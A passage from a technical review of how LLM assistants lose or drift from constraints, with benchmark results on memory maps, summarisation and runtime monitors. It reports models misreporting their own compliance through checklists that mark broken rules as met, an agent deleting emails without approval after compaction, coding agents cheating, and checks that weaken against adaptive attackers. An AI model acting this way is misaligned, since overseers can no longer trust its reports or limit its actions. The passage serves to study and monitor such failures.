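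An output with no matching claim in the map is ungrounded by definition, so the check raises an alarm if the assistant correctly tells a customer that Lisbon is in Portugal and nobody has said so in the conversation. It also raises one when the assistant draws a new and correct conclusion from recorded facts, unless a program first adds that conclusion and its supports to the map. In a hypothetical case where 30 of 100 sound claims are new to the conversation, the false-alarm rate is at least 30%, however accurate the map is. The formal check returns the same result, "ungrounded" with an empty set of supports, for a new claim and for one with a failed support. An operator should separate them, because a new claim needs evidence, while someone needs to reconsider a claim whose support has failed.

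Requiring every recorded support to stand also causes false alarms. Suppose the assistant says that a hotel is open in May, and the map links this claim to the hotel's website and to a confirmation by phone. If someone withdraws the website entry, the rule treats the claim as ungrounded, although the phone call is sufficient evidence. The rule suits Alice's assumptions, because she needed all of them, but it doesn't suit independent sources for the same fact, since each added source is one more whose withdrawal would trigger an alarm.

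He and colleagues also prove that no standing claim is the target of a recorded attack, and call the set of these claims conflict-free. The claims can still contradict each other in meaning, because the rules for operations treat a new value for an attribute as another observation unless the speaker explicitly rejects the old one. The allowances of 20 kg and 23 kg would then both stand, and the check would accept either.

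### Results with structured updates

The main experiments use the map to select evidence for a model that answers questions. In the first set, the engine receives each change in structured form, so the Interpreter can't introduce errors.

*ReviseQA* contains 930 logic scenarios. Each applies seven edits to a set of premises, and after every edit the model must say whether a conclusion holds. A scenario counts as correct up to a given edit only if the model has answered every question so far correctly. The fact-consolidation task of *MemoryAgentBench* presents between 455 and 18,332 numbered facts, of which 35% to 40% are later replaced by new values. Each question is about a current value and requires either one fact or a chain of several. Each cell below gives the score with ordinary retrieval, then with the map.

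| Answering model | ReviseQA, first two edits | ReviseQA, all seven edits | Fact consolidation, one fact | Fact consolidation, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% / 54% | 15% / 20% | 46% / 98% | 4% / 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% / 57% | 17% / 23% | 76% / 94% | 8% / 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% / 61% | 28% / 31% | 92% / 98% | 8% / 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% / 51% | 12% / 16% | 71% / 97% | 7% / 72% |
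| GPT-4o | 51% / 63% | 24% / 35% | 95% / 98% | 13% / 74% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may handle replaced facts better without help, in which case the gains would be smaller.

A control experiment shows where the gains on fact consolidation come from. Using GPT-4o-mini, He and colleagues kept the ordinary retrieval method but let it search only facts that had not been replaced. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98% on questions that need one fact, so removing replaced facts accounts for the whole gain. It rose only from 7% to 23% on questions that need several facts. The rest of the increase, to 72%, came from following links between facts, for example from a sport to its country of origin and then to that country's capital. These links connect facts that mention the same thing, but neither fact is a reason for the other. On ReviseQA, ordinary retrieval already searched the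 edited premises, so the map's advantage there probably comes from selecting the premises relevant to the conclusion.

The task's labels limit the score a system can get on questions that need several facts. For 61 of the 400 questions, He and colleagues found only one chain of facts leading to the expected answer, and it includes a replaced fact. The expected answer to one question is New Delhi, as the capital of India, but a later fact in the stream changes the capital to Grosseto, so a system that correctly uses the later fact loses the point.

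A better test of retraction uses *RECON*, a benchmark of investigation files that come with the dependencies between their steps. In each of 64 scenarios, one step fails and the system must list every step that depends on it. The full query returned the exact set in all 64 and the one-step query in 13. But the expected answers are the steps reachable through the supplied links, so any correct implementation would get all 64 right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *PACMI* that such scores on their own benchmark, which also supplies the links, verify the implementation and don't show an advantage over other methods. GPT-4o also found all 64 sets when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the whole file's dependency structure. When the dependencies are known, either method can easily list what a retraction affects, though the query takes much less compute.

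### Results from raw text

In the second set of runs, GPT-4o served as the Interpreter and produced every update from the text. On ReviseQA, it removed a premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a premise supporting the conclusion. Every answering model's accuracy, both after two edits and after seven, stayed within 2.3 percentage points of its accuracy in the structured runs. On fact consolidation, He and colleagues tested three answering models on the two shorter streams, and accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

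These texts are easy to interpret, since ReviseQA states each edit explicitly and the fact-consolidation task uses short, regular sentences. *BEAM*, which has 20 long conversations and 400 questions, is closer to ordinary use and has no structured updates. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over the five answering models, the map scored 0.323 and retrieval 0.306. When the conversation had later revised a premise of the answer, both scores were low, at 0.249 for the map and 0.202 for retrieval, and the map's lead was statistically significant for three of the five models. When every premise still stood, the map scored 0.347 and retrieval 0.353. He and colleagues used the map itself to decide which questions had a revised premise, so if the Interpreter missed a revision, the question would be counted as having none.

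He and colleagues also measured how accurately four models choose among the eight operations. They used two conversations they had written themselves, one about debugging a system failure (13 turns) and one about the choice of Yjs (19 turns). F1 gives partial credit for a turn with several operations, while an exact match requires the full set. Each cell gives F1, then the share of exact matches.

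| Interpreter | Debugging, definitions only | Debugging, with summaries of the map | Four turning points, with summaries of the map | Choice of Yjs, definitions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 / 54% | 0.91 / 63% | 0.83 / 30% | 0.85 / 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 / 40% | 0.81 / 52% | 0.74 / 50% | 0.80 / 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 / 26% | 0.59 / 29% | 0.47 / 0% | 0.75 / 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 / 20% | 0.65 / 32% | 0.56 / 15% | 0.66 / 33% |

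The turning points are the turns in the debugging conversation that change which claims stand or what the engineers consider possible. At one, Carol realises that the login failures are overloading the database, when the team had assumed the reverse. These turns matter most for retraction, and no model labelled more than half of them exactly. Labelling a question as an observation is harmless if nothing else depends on it, but if the Interpreter misses a "revise", the withdrawn claim still stands, and so does every conclusion that depends on it.

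The scores cover only the type of operation, not whether the Interpreter linked each claim to the right supports, and the groundedness check depends on those links. He and colleagues also report no detection or false-alarm rates for the check, since the question-answering tests use the map to supply evidence before the model answers.

### Missing and mistaken links

Wang and colleagues did measure the harm from missing links in the experiment with the revoked key. They compared the memory of separate facts with Tether, a version that also stores the exact items each passed check relied on. When anything in that chain fails, Tether marks the result as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again. When OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, a 2026 model, both wrote the memory and acted on it, the share of failing objects published because of a failure further up the chain fell from 62% to 0.3% with Tether.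 The agent also ran 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything.

In those histories, the user stated the links in the same session as the check, but in a further test the links sometimes came in a separate session.

| When the user states the links | Links recorded | Failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
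| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Across all three timings, the agent published 1 of the 370 failing objects whose chains were complete in memory and 40 of the 81 whose chains lacked a link. The method for following links was the same throughout, so the difference came from what the memory had recorded. A company can reduce the number of missing links by having the assistant store its reasons when it answers, while the entries it used are still in view.

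Mistaken links do less harm under this design. Adding false links equal to 20% of the real ones did not make the agent publish more failing objects, but it doubled the checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30. Deleting 20% of the real links raised the share of failing objects published to 21.2%. Recording a doubtful link is therefore better than omitting it if a second check takes little compute. Doubtful links do much more harm if every alarm blocks a reply.

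Dependencies between entries are harder to extract when they aren't stated, since two entries can concern the same trip without either depending on the other. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for governing shared agent memory, a later discussion of train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a new destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old one. *TRACE* uses a language model to identify these dependencies, but the model isn't guaranteed to find them all.

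*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system that tests each possible dependency between two statements by checking whether the second would still hold if the first no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. In one example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at three o'clock is feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, and the review loses its support although nobody has mentioned the review. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, StateGraph recovered dependencies from the conversations with an F1 of only 61.7%.

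StateGraph also addresses the problem of the hotel with two sources. Before withdrawing a conclusion, it looks for independent evidence that still supports it. It wrongly withdrew 5.2% of conclusions with this step and 21.0% without it. The test was small, and the researchers did not record how many runs each figure combines, but the large difference suggests that a check that rejects a conclusion whenever any of its supports is withdrawn would raise many false alarms in ordinary conversations.

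An operator who can't extract links reliably can use a simpler rule that doesn't need them, which is to treat every result stored before the latest failure as unsettled. In the tests of Tether, over the same three timings, an agent using this rule published none of the 451 failing objects, but it ran 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 for Tether. The rule is practical if retractions are rare, but if the travel company withdrew an entry every day, it would have to recheck nearly everything it has stored.

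## How drift differs from contradiction

An assistant's behaviour can get worse even if all its statements agree with the record and rest on facts that are still true. The travel assistant's constraint profile forbids it to promise refunds, because staff decide on each request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund before travelling, and the assistant replies, "You'll get your money back." Staff approve nearly all such requests, so the statement usually turns out to be true, and it doesn't contradict the record or the assistant's other replies. In March, 2% of replies contain such a promise. The share rises to 8% by June and stays there. No contradiction check has raised an alarm, but the assistant has drifted from its profile.

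Recognising drift takes more evidence than recognising a contradiction, because random variation and a legitimate change have to be ruled out.

| Case | Example | Evidence needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A reply says that customers may ask for refunds after travel | The reply and the record |
| Random variation | Seven replies promise refunds in one week and four in the next | Replies from many weeks |
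| Legitimate change | The company begins to guarantee refunds for flights that the airline cancels, and promises become more common | The replies and the history of the profile |
| Drift | Promises rise from 2% to 8% of replies and stay there, although nobody has changed the rule | Replies from many weeks and the history of the profile |

If the assistant answers 200 customers a week and the true rate stays at 2%, it averages four promises a week. By chance alone, it will make seven or more in about one week in nine. Distinguishing such a week from the start of a lasting change requires a statistical test on a longer series.

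A legitimate change needs someone with the authority to make it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, treat a constraint as in force until someone revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, rank instructions by source: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, then the user's message, the earlier conversation and the output of tools. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a higher source. The profile sets no language, so a customer's request for a reply in Spanish changes what the assistant should do. But if a customer writes "just promise me the refund" and the assistant complies, it has broken its profile.

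Most experiments on drift track changes from turn to turn within a conversation, not over weeks of deployment, and the two can give different results. Suppose an assistant promises refunds in 1% of first replies and 8% of tenth replies. Its weekly rate of refund promises stays constant as long as conversation lengths do, but rises if customers start having longer conversations, even though the model behaves as before.

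### Satisfiable drift and DRIFT-BENCH

Kawada (2026) built the benchmark DRIFT-BENCH to separate two kinds of error within a conversation, in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*. Its 816 test problems cover logic grids, scheduling and seating plans. Over four to ten turns, a user adds one to three constraints per turn, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday". After each turn, the model must return a complete solution that satisfies every constraint so far. A program extracts the new constraints and adds them to a record, which Kawada calls a ledger.

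A solver then runs two tests. Let L be the constraints in the record and Φ(A) the constraints that an answer A imposes, such as "Bob is on Tuesday". SAT(L) means that all the constraints in L can hold together.

| Outcome | Record alone | Record and answer together |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | SAT(L) | SAT(L ∪ Φ(A)) |
| Satisfiable drift | SAT(L) | not SAT(L ∪ Φ(A)) |
| Contradiction | not SAT(L) | not SAT(L ∪ Φ(A)) |

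Satisfiable drift occurs when the stored commitments remain consistent with one another but the returned answer violates them. A consistency check on the stored state computes only SAT(L), which does not depend on the answer, so the result is the same whichever day the answer gives Bob.

Kawada uses "contradiction" only for conflicts within the record. In the ordinary sense, an answer that puts Bob on Tuesday also contradicts the entry about Bob, and a checker that compares each claim with the record could catch it. "Satisfiable drift" refers to a single violation rather than a trend.

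Kawada compared four methods on four open-weight models. Direct prompts the model for an answer, Chain-of-Thought prompts it to reason first, and Ledger adds the stored constraints to the prompt. MUS-Repair checks the answer and lets the model retry up to twice.

MUS stands for minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that cannot all hold, although removing any one of them leaves a set that can. Suppose the record for a day trip contains these four constraints:

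1. The museum visit is before lunch.
2. Lunch is before the boat trip.
3. The boat trip is before the museum visit.
4. Lunch is at one o'clock.

The first three form a circle, so no timetable satisfies them all. Removing any one of them leaves a workable order. Without the third, for example, the order can be museum, lunch, boat. The minimal unsatisfiable subset is therefore {1, 2, 3}. The time of lunch isn't part of the conflict.

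MUS-Repair tells the model that the record is unsatisfiable and lists these three constraints. After the model answers again, the program extracts the turn's constraints afresh, adds them to the record from the previous turn and repeats both tests. If the extractor had reversed the third constraint by mistake, the second attempt can remove the error. When the record is consistent but the answer violates it, there is no unsatisfiable subset to send, so the program tells the model only that there is a conflict, not which constraints the answer violated.

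| Model | Accuracy, best other method | Accuracy, MUS-Repair | Remaining errors | Share that were satisfiable drift | Alarms for an inconsistent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 3,970 | 100% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 3,504 | 98.1% | 212 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 1,775 | 99.9% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 2,117 | 99.9% | 4 |

MUS-Repair beat the next-best method by 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points, and 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. Kawada concludes that repair removes contradictions from a model's outputs but does not stop the model from losing earlier commitments.

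The last column of the table weakens the first half of that conclusion. Across all attempts, three of the four models produced an inconsistent record at most four times, so repair had almost no contradictions to remove. Minimal unsatisfiable subsets also can't explain gpt-oss-20b's 15.0-point gain, because the program had reason to send one only about twice. The gain probably comes from checking the answer and allowing further attempts, but the experiment didn't give the other methods extra attempts for comparison.

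Contradictions are rare in the benchmark because its problem generator rejects any new constraint that conflicts with earlier ones. A record can become inconsistent only if the model or the extractor makes a mistake. Real customers change their minds, so a record of their requests would contain more conflicts. Kawada logged error types only for MUS-Repair, so the share of satisfiable drift under the other methods is unknown.

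"Forget" may also be the wrong word. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b solved 87% of scheduling turns but only 36% of seating turns, although the seating problems had slightly fewer constraints on average. Seating plans require a globally consistent arrangement of six to eight people, and a model that can't find one will violate some constraint even if it has kept track of them all. Whichever the cause, a system has to compare its answer with the record, because a consistent record doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

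That comparison is simple in DRIFT-BENCH because a complete answer fixes every value. A program can therefore test each constraint separately and list the ones the answer violates. Kawada proposes sending this list to the model, which could help because the general notice worked poorly. After repair, Qwen3-8B was right in only 4.0% of the cases where its original answer had conflicted with the record, and gpt-oss-20b in 33.3%.

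### DriftBench and rules that models can restate

DriftBench, a different benchmark with nearly the same name, tests whether forgetting causes drift. Kruthof (2026) introduced it in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, earlier titled *Models Recall What They Violate*. The benchmark contains 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit, and a list of banned moves. Seven models wrote research proposals in 2,116 runs. In the pressure condition, the user asked over six turns for more novelty, more rigor or an additional component. In other runs, the user asked for a single proposal or wrote only "Continue."

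After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. Every restatement that fit within the output limit passed the 80% accuracy threshold. The longest conversation filled 6.3% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the constraints were always available to the model.

The proposals still departed from the constraints. Kruthof calls a run "knows-but-violates" if the model restated the constraints correctly but its final proposal stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate of such runs under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the effect of pressure was similar with both. On a scale from 0 to 4, average adherence fell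 by 0.32 points with one judge and 0.34 with the other.

Most of these departures were mild. Opus rated 91% of the knows-but-violates runs just one point below full adherence, which means a constraint was stretched but not broken. But human raters found more outright violations than the judge did, with at least one in 7.7% of single proposals and 36.6% of proposals written under pressure.

Drift is a rise in how often a model departs from a constraint over a conversation, so a high rate alone doesn't measure it. When Kruthof had Opus rescore two of the models turn by turn, Gemini Flash-Lite had already departed from a constraint in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, before the user had applied any pressure. The share rose to 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5.

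Some of the rise may come from models obeying the latest request. None of the user's messages revoked a constraint, but "add one more component" can be hard to satisfy within a fixed budget, and a user might accept a small overrun. The model should point out such a conflict and ask. Kruthof found that the five commercial models openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of 282 departures. In most of the others, the final message had a checklist that included the constraint, nearly always marked as met, and none of the checklists noted a departure. An operator therefore can't use a model's own checklist as evidence that it followed the rules.

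### Whether drift grows with the length of a conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 paper's hypothesis as attention decay, in which the system prompt has less weight relative to everything after it as the conversation gets longer.

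Later experiments on models newer than those of 2024 also found a decline. Leins and colleagues had four 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four judges who did not know the assigned role rated the symptoms in each four-turn segment. Three measures slowed the drift but did not stop it. Repeating the full role description during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%, and instructions that named the specific behaviour to correct reduced it by 87%.

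*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. One explanation is that a required phrase appears in each of the model's earlier replies and serves as an example, while correctly omitting a phrase provides no visible example. Padding of equal length did not reproduce the effect, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length.

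Accuracy in DRIFT-BENCH also falls with each turn. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. But the number of constraints grows by about 1.7 a turn. If the model had a constant, independent 5% chance of violating each constraint, its accuracy would be 0.95^1.7, or about 92%, at turn 1 and 0.95^17, or about 42%, at turn 10. These figures are close to the measured ones, so the decline doesn't show that the model became less reliable at following individual constraints.

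Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both tasks, divergence fluctuated within a band and did not grow steadily.

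Dongre and colleagues model this as an equilibrium. If Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, they fit the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise

A negative b means a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn, which the paper interprets as a restoring force. The average change is zero at the equilibrium D\* = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, so D\* is about 14.8.

However, a slope near −1 can arise without a restoring force. If each turn's divergence is an independent random draw with mean μ, the expected change is μ − Dₜ, which is the same line with a = μ and b = −1. High values then tend to be followed by lower ones because they are above average, and D\* is the average divergence. The fitted slope for the 70-billion-parameter model is almost exactly what independent draws would give.

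Some of the other fits don't match the theory. In the fitted line, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + b at each turn, so it shrinks only if b is between −2 and 0. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which implies growing swings. Reminders also raised the 70-billion-parameter model's estimated equilibrium from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues report a consistent downward shift. In the customer task, the simpler averages do support the value of reminders, which lowered divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's score from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

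The flat trajectories are therefore better supported than the equilibrium model, and they don't contradict the studies that found a decline, because divergence from GPT-4.1 doesn't measure compliance with a rule. Divergence can stay low while compliance falls if both models begin to promise refunds, and it rises when one model phrases a correct answer differently without breaking any rule. The conversations also lasted only about eight to ten turns, whereas the fall in compliance with prohibitions was measured up to turn 16.

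Kruthof's turn-by-turn scores show both patterns in the same conversations. Flash-Lite's adherence fell sharply at turn 2 and then stayed roughly level, while the proposals kept getting more complex. Whether drift levels off depends on the trait and the model. Drift that levels off may still be unacceptable, since most of Flash-Lite's proposals were out of compliance by then. The travel company should measure how often the model breaks its rules at turns 1, 5 and 15 before deciding how long a conversation can safely run.

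### Violations that a model can detect but doesn't avoid

Kariyappa and Suh tested how the distance between an instruction and a later, conflicting message affects compliance with the instruction. The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to answer only in English, and the last message asked for a reply in French. They inserted harmless exchanges on other subjects between the two. The model followed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases with one inserted exchange and in none with eight.

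The same model was almost perfectly accurate when asked directly whether the last message conflicted with the system prompt, or whether the reply had violated that prompt. Its accuracy did not fall as the conversation grew. As in Kruthof's result, the instruction was available and the model could apply it when that was the only task, but did not apply it while writing the answer.

The fall to zero comes from one model and one artificial conflict. On a set of 1,860 safety conflicts, such as attempts to extract a secret from the system prompt, the same model remained highly compliant at every length tested. A reply in French is also unusually easy to recognise as a violation, so a detector would probably be less accurate on a subtler fault, such as a refund promise phrased as reassurance.

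Kariyappa and Suh also examined the reasoning that models wrote before they answered and sorted the failures by the first step that went wrong. A model can miss the relevant instruction, prioritize the wrong one, or decide correctly and then write something else. In one example of the third failure, the reasoning included that the reply must not contain a secret access code, but the reply restated the system prompt as pseudocode, including the access code. Longer conversations mainly increased missed instructions in tasks about format and wording, but the most common failure varied by model and task.

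Two runtime checks use the model's ability to detect violations. The first runs while the model answers and tests whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the system discards the answer, inserts a warning and starts again. This check adds little delay in ordinary use, but it can't catch cases where the model makes the correct decision and fails to carry it out. The second reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. It covers all three failures but delays every reply. Across three models, the better check reduced violations in rule-following tasks by 81% to 99%. With GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attackers who adapted to the check.

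### How summaries and delegation lose constraints

In all these experiments, the instruction stayed in the conversation. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, however, many systems have a model summarise it, then delete the original text and continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove the instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from dilution, in which the instruction is still present but has less influence. The difference affects the remedy, because a model can't check whether it has broken an instruction that is no longer in its context.

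Wang and colleagues asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). When the user restated the constraint after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so keeping a constraint in the context reduces violations but does not prevent all of them.

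In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of the constraints on average. The loss is probably smaller in ordinary use, because most of the summarising models were small or medium-sized, and many of the conversations were separate exchanges joined together, so the constraint had little connection with the later text.

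Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real programming sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A likely reason is that a model needs the build requirements to continue the task and can often recover them from the files it has written. The travel assistant's rules about promising refunds and citing the policy belong to the kinds that summaries drop more often.

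Models lose more rules as they summarize repeatedly. Salle and colleagues gave three strong 2026 models programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Each summary starts from the one before, so a lost rule does not return unless someone repeats it. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Cheating started before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain when it began.

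Task scores often didn't show that constraints had been lost. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, performance hardly changed with how often the context was compacted. A consistency check wouldn't detect the loss either, since removing a constraint from a consistent set can't make the set inconsistent. Comparing the answer with the summary also fails, because an answer that breaks a missing rule can still satisfy all the remaining ones. Detecting the loss requires a copy of the constraints that compaction doesn't rewrite.

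The software that Salle and colleagues used keeps the system prompt when it replaces the conversation with a summary, so an operator's rules in that prompt survive, but a customer's instruction such as "don't book anything yet" may be lost. To preserve such instructions, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the system appended to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

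When one agent delegates part of a task to another, a constraint can similarly be lost or changed. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a rule against deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". In the other, permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit them. Each agent may follow the instructions it received, so a check on any one agent can pass even though the system has broken the original rule. These examples show how this can happen but don't show how common it is.

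Handing a conversation from one model to another can also change behaviour, even when the second model receives the text intact. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last. They found that even one turn by a different model could shift performance compared with conversations that a single model completed. An operator whose system switches to a backup model when the main one is busy may therefore see drift that neither model shows alone.

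Li, Ma and colleagues propose storing each safety rule outside the conversation as a signed entry with a version, a scope, an expiry date and a test that a program can run. Before any critical action, the system would apply the current rules to the action itself, however the agent's instructions had changed. The guarantee holds only if every critical action passes through the check and each test correctly represents its rule. The travel company could write a reliable test for "never issue a refund without staff approval", but would find it much harder to write one for "keep a neutral tone".

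## Measuring distance from a constraint profile

To tell whether its assistant is drifting, the travel company needs a number that staff can compare from month to month for each entry in its constraint profile. Suppose the company adds a fourth rule requiring the assistant to confirm a customer's identity before giving details of an order.

| Rule | Where it applies | Number to track |
|---|---|---|
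| Never promise a refund | Replies about refunds | Share that promise one |
| Always cite the policy | Replies that state a company rule | Share with no citation |
| Confirm identity before giving order details | Conversations that include order details | Share in which the details came too early |
| Keep a neutral tone | All replies | Average tone score, and share of replies beyond a limit |

A reply either promises a refund or doesn't, so the company can track a violation rate, which is the number of replies that break the rule divided by the number to which it applies. Dividing by all replies would make the rate also depend on how often the rule applies. Suppose any reply that states a company rule must include a citation, and that 200 of 1,000 weekly replies state one but 12 of those lack the citation. The violation rate is 6%, while 1.2% of all replies lack a required citation. If the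 number of replies that state a company rule doubles, the total stays at 1,000 and the assistant still omits the citation 6% of the time, the second figure rises to 2.4% even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

Tone comes in degrees, so it needs a graded score. The average score alone may not reveal a change, because it can stay the same when a few replies become gushing and the rest become slightly cooler. In that case, the share of replies beyond a limit would still rise.

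A profile can reveal only the changes someone thought to measure. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, compare several kinds of monitoring and note that checks of declared rules can miss changes no rule covers. If the assistant began recommending a rival's hotels, none of the four numbers above would change. The company can reduce this risk by also tracking traits that have no right value. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for drift in long coding sessions, records hedging, expressive language, explicit commitments, em dashes, line breaks and reply length. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read some replies.

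### Rules about the order of events

A program can't check the identity rule one reply at a time, because "your order went out on 3 March" is acceptable after the customer has confirmed who she is and a violation before that. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its most common form, Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives examples from business, such as not shipping a product until payment is confirmed.

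TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies temporal logic to conversations. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explain that it treats a conversation as a sequence of events, converts the messages into simple true-or-false statements, and checks safety rules written in past-time LTL. The past-time version refers only to the present and earlier messages. If d means "this message gives order details" and i means "this message confirms the customer's identity", the travel company's rule is

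d → once(i)

Here "once(i)" is true if i is true now or was true at any earlier message. The rule must hold at every message.

| Message | d | i | once(i) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks about order 4417 | No | No | No | Rule holds |
| Assistant gives the dispatch date | Yes | No | No | Violation |
| Customer enters the code sent to her phone | No | Yes | Yes | Rule holds |
| Assistant gives the delivery address | Yes | No | Yes | Rule holds |

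The program only has to store whether i has ever been true, so the check takes the same amount of computation at message 400 as at message 4. The check can also run before a reply goes out, since its result doesn't depend on later messages.

Some rules depend on later messages. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. An invoice that is unpaid after a month doesn't yet break the rule, because the company could still pay it. To get a verdict at runtime, the company has to add a deadline.

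Temporal logic doesn't directly produce the rates that drift monitoring needs. Kekatos and colleagues note that ordinary past-time LTL can't count, so it can't express a limit on a rate over a rolling window. They recommend a richer logic or a language for processing data streams. The travel company could also keep the simple rule, store one verdict per conversation, and have ordinary code count the violations each week.

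The logic is exact, but its input labels may be wrong. Suppose a language model labels the messages and wrongly reports an identity confirmation in 1% of them, with independent errors. In a conversation of 20 messages, the probability of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and after that error the monitor accepts every disclosure. If the model misses a real confirmation, every later disclosure raises a false alarm. The company can avoid both errors by taking i from its login system. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), similarly applies its rules to an agent's structured commands to other software. These commands leave less to interpret than free text.

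The formula can also fail to match the rule people intended. For example, a customer might confirm her identity and then ask about a stranger's order. The formula accepts a reply that answers her, because it doesn't link the confirmation to the order. A proof that the assistant always satisfies the formula would not rule out this failure.

Even so, having a language model label events and a program apply the logic seems to work better than asking a language model to judge the whole conversation. Alamdari and colleagues found that models became much less accurate at judging such rules as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules and event types grew. When the work was split, even small models matched or beat leading models that acted as judges. Kekatos and colleagues don't give error rates for TemporalGuard, so its accuracy on real conversations is unknown.

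### Nautilus Compass and reference sentences

One way to measure a graded trait is to compare a text's similarity to examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that does this for AI coding assistants, using short first-person descriptions of behaviour as reference sentences. One wanted sentence describes checking the live website after releasing new software. An unwanted one is "I see systemctl active and assume deploy succeeded", which describes checking only that the server program is running.

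Compass converts the text and each reference sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and computes the cosine similarity of each pair, which is higher when the two embeddings point in more similar directions. It then averages the three highest similarities to wanted sentences, does the same for unwanted sentences, and subtracts:

score = mean of top three (wanted) − mean of top three (unwanted)

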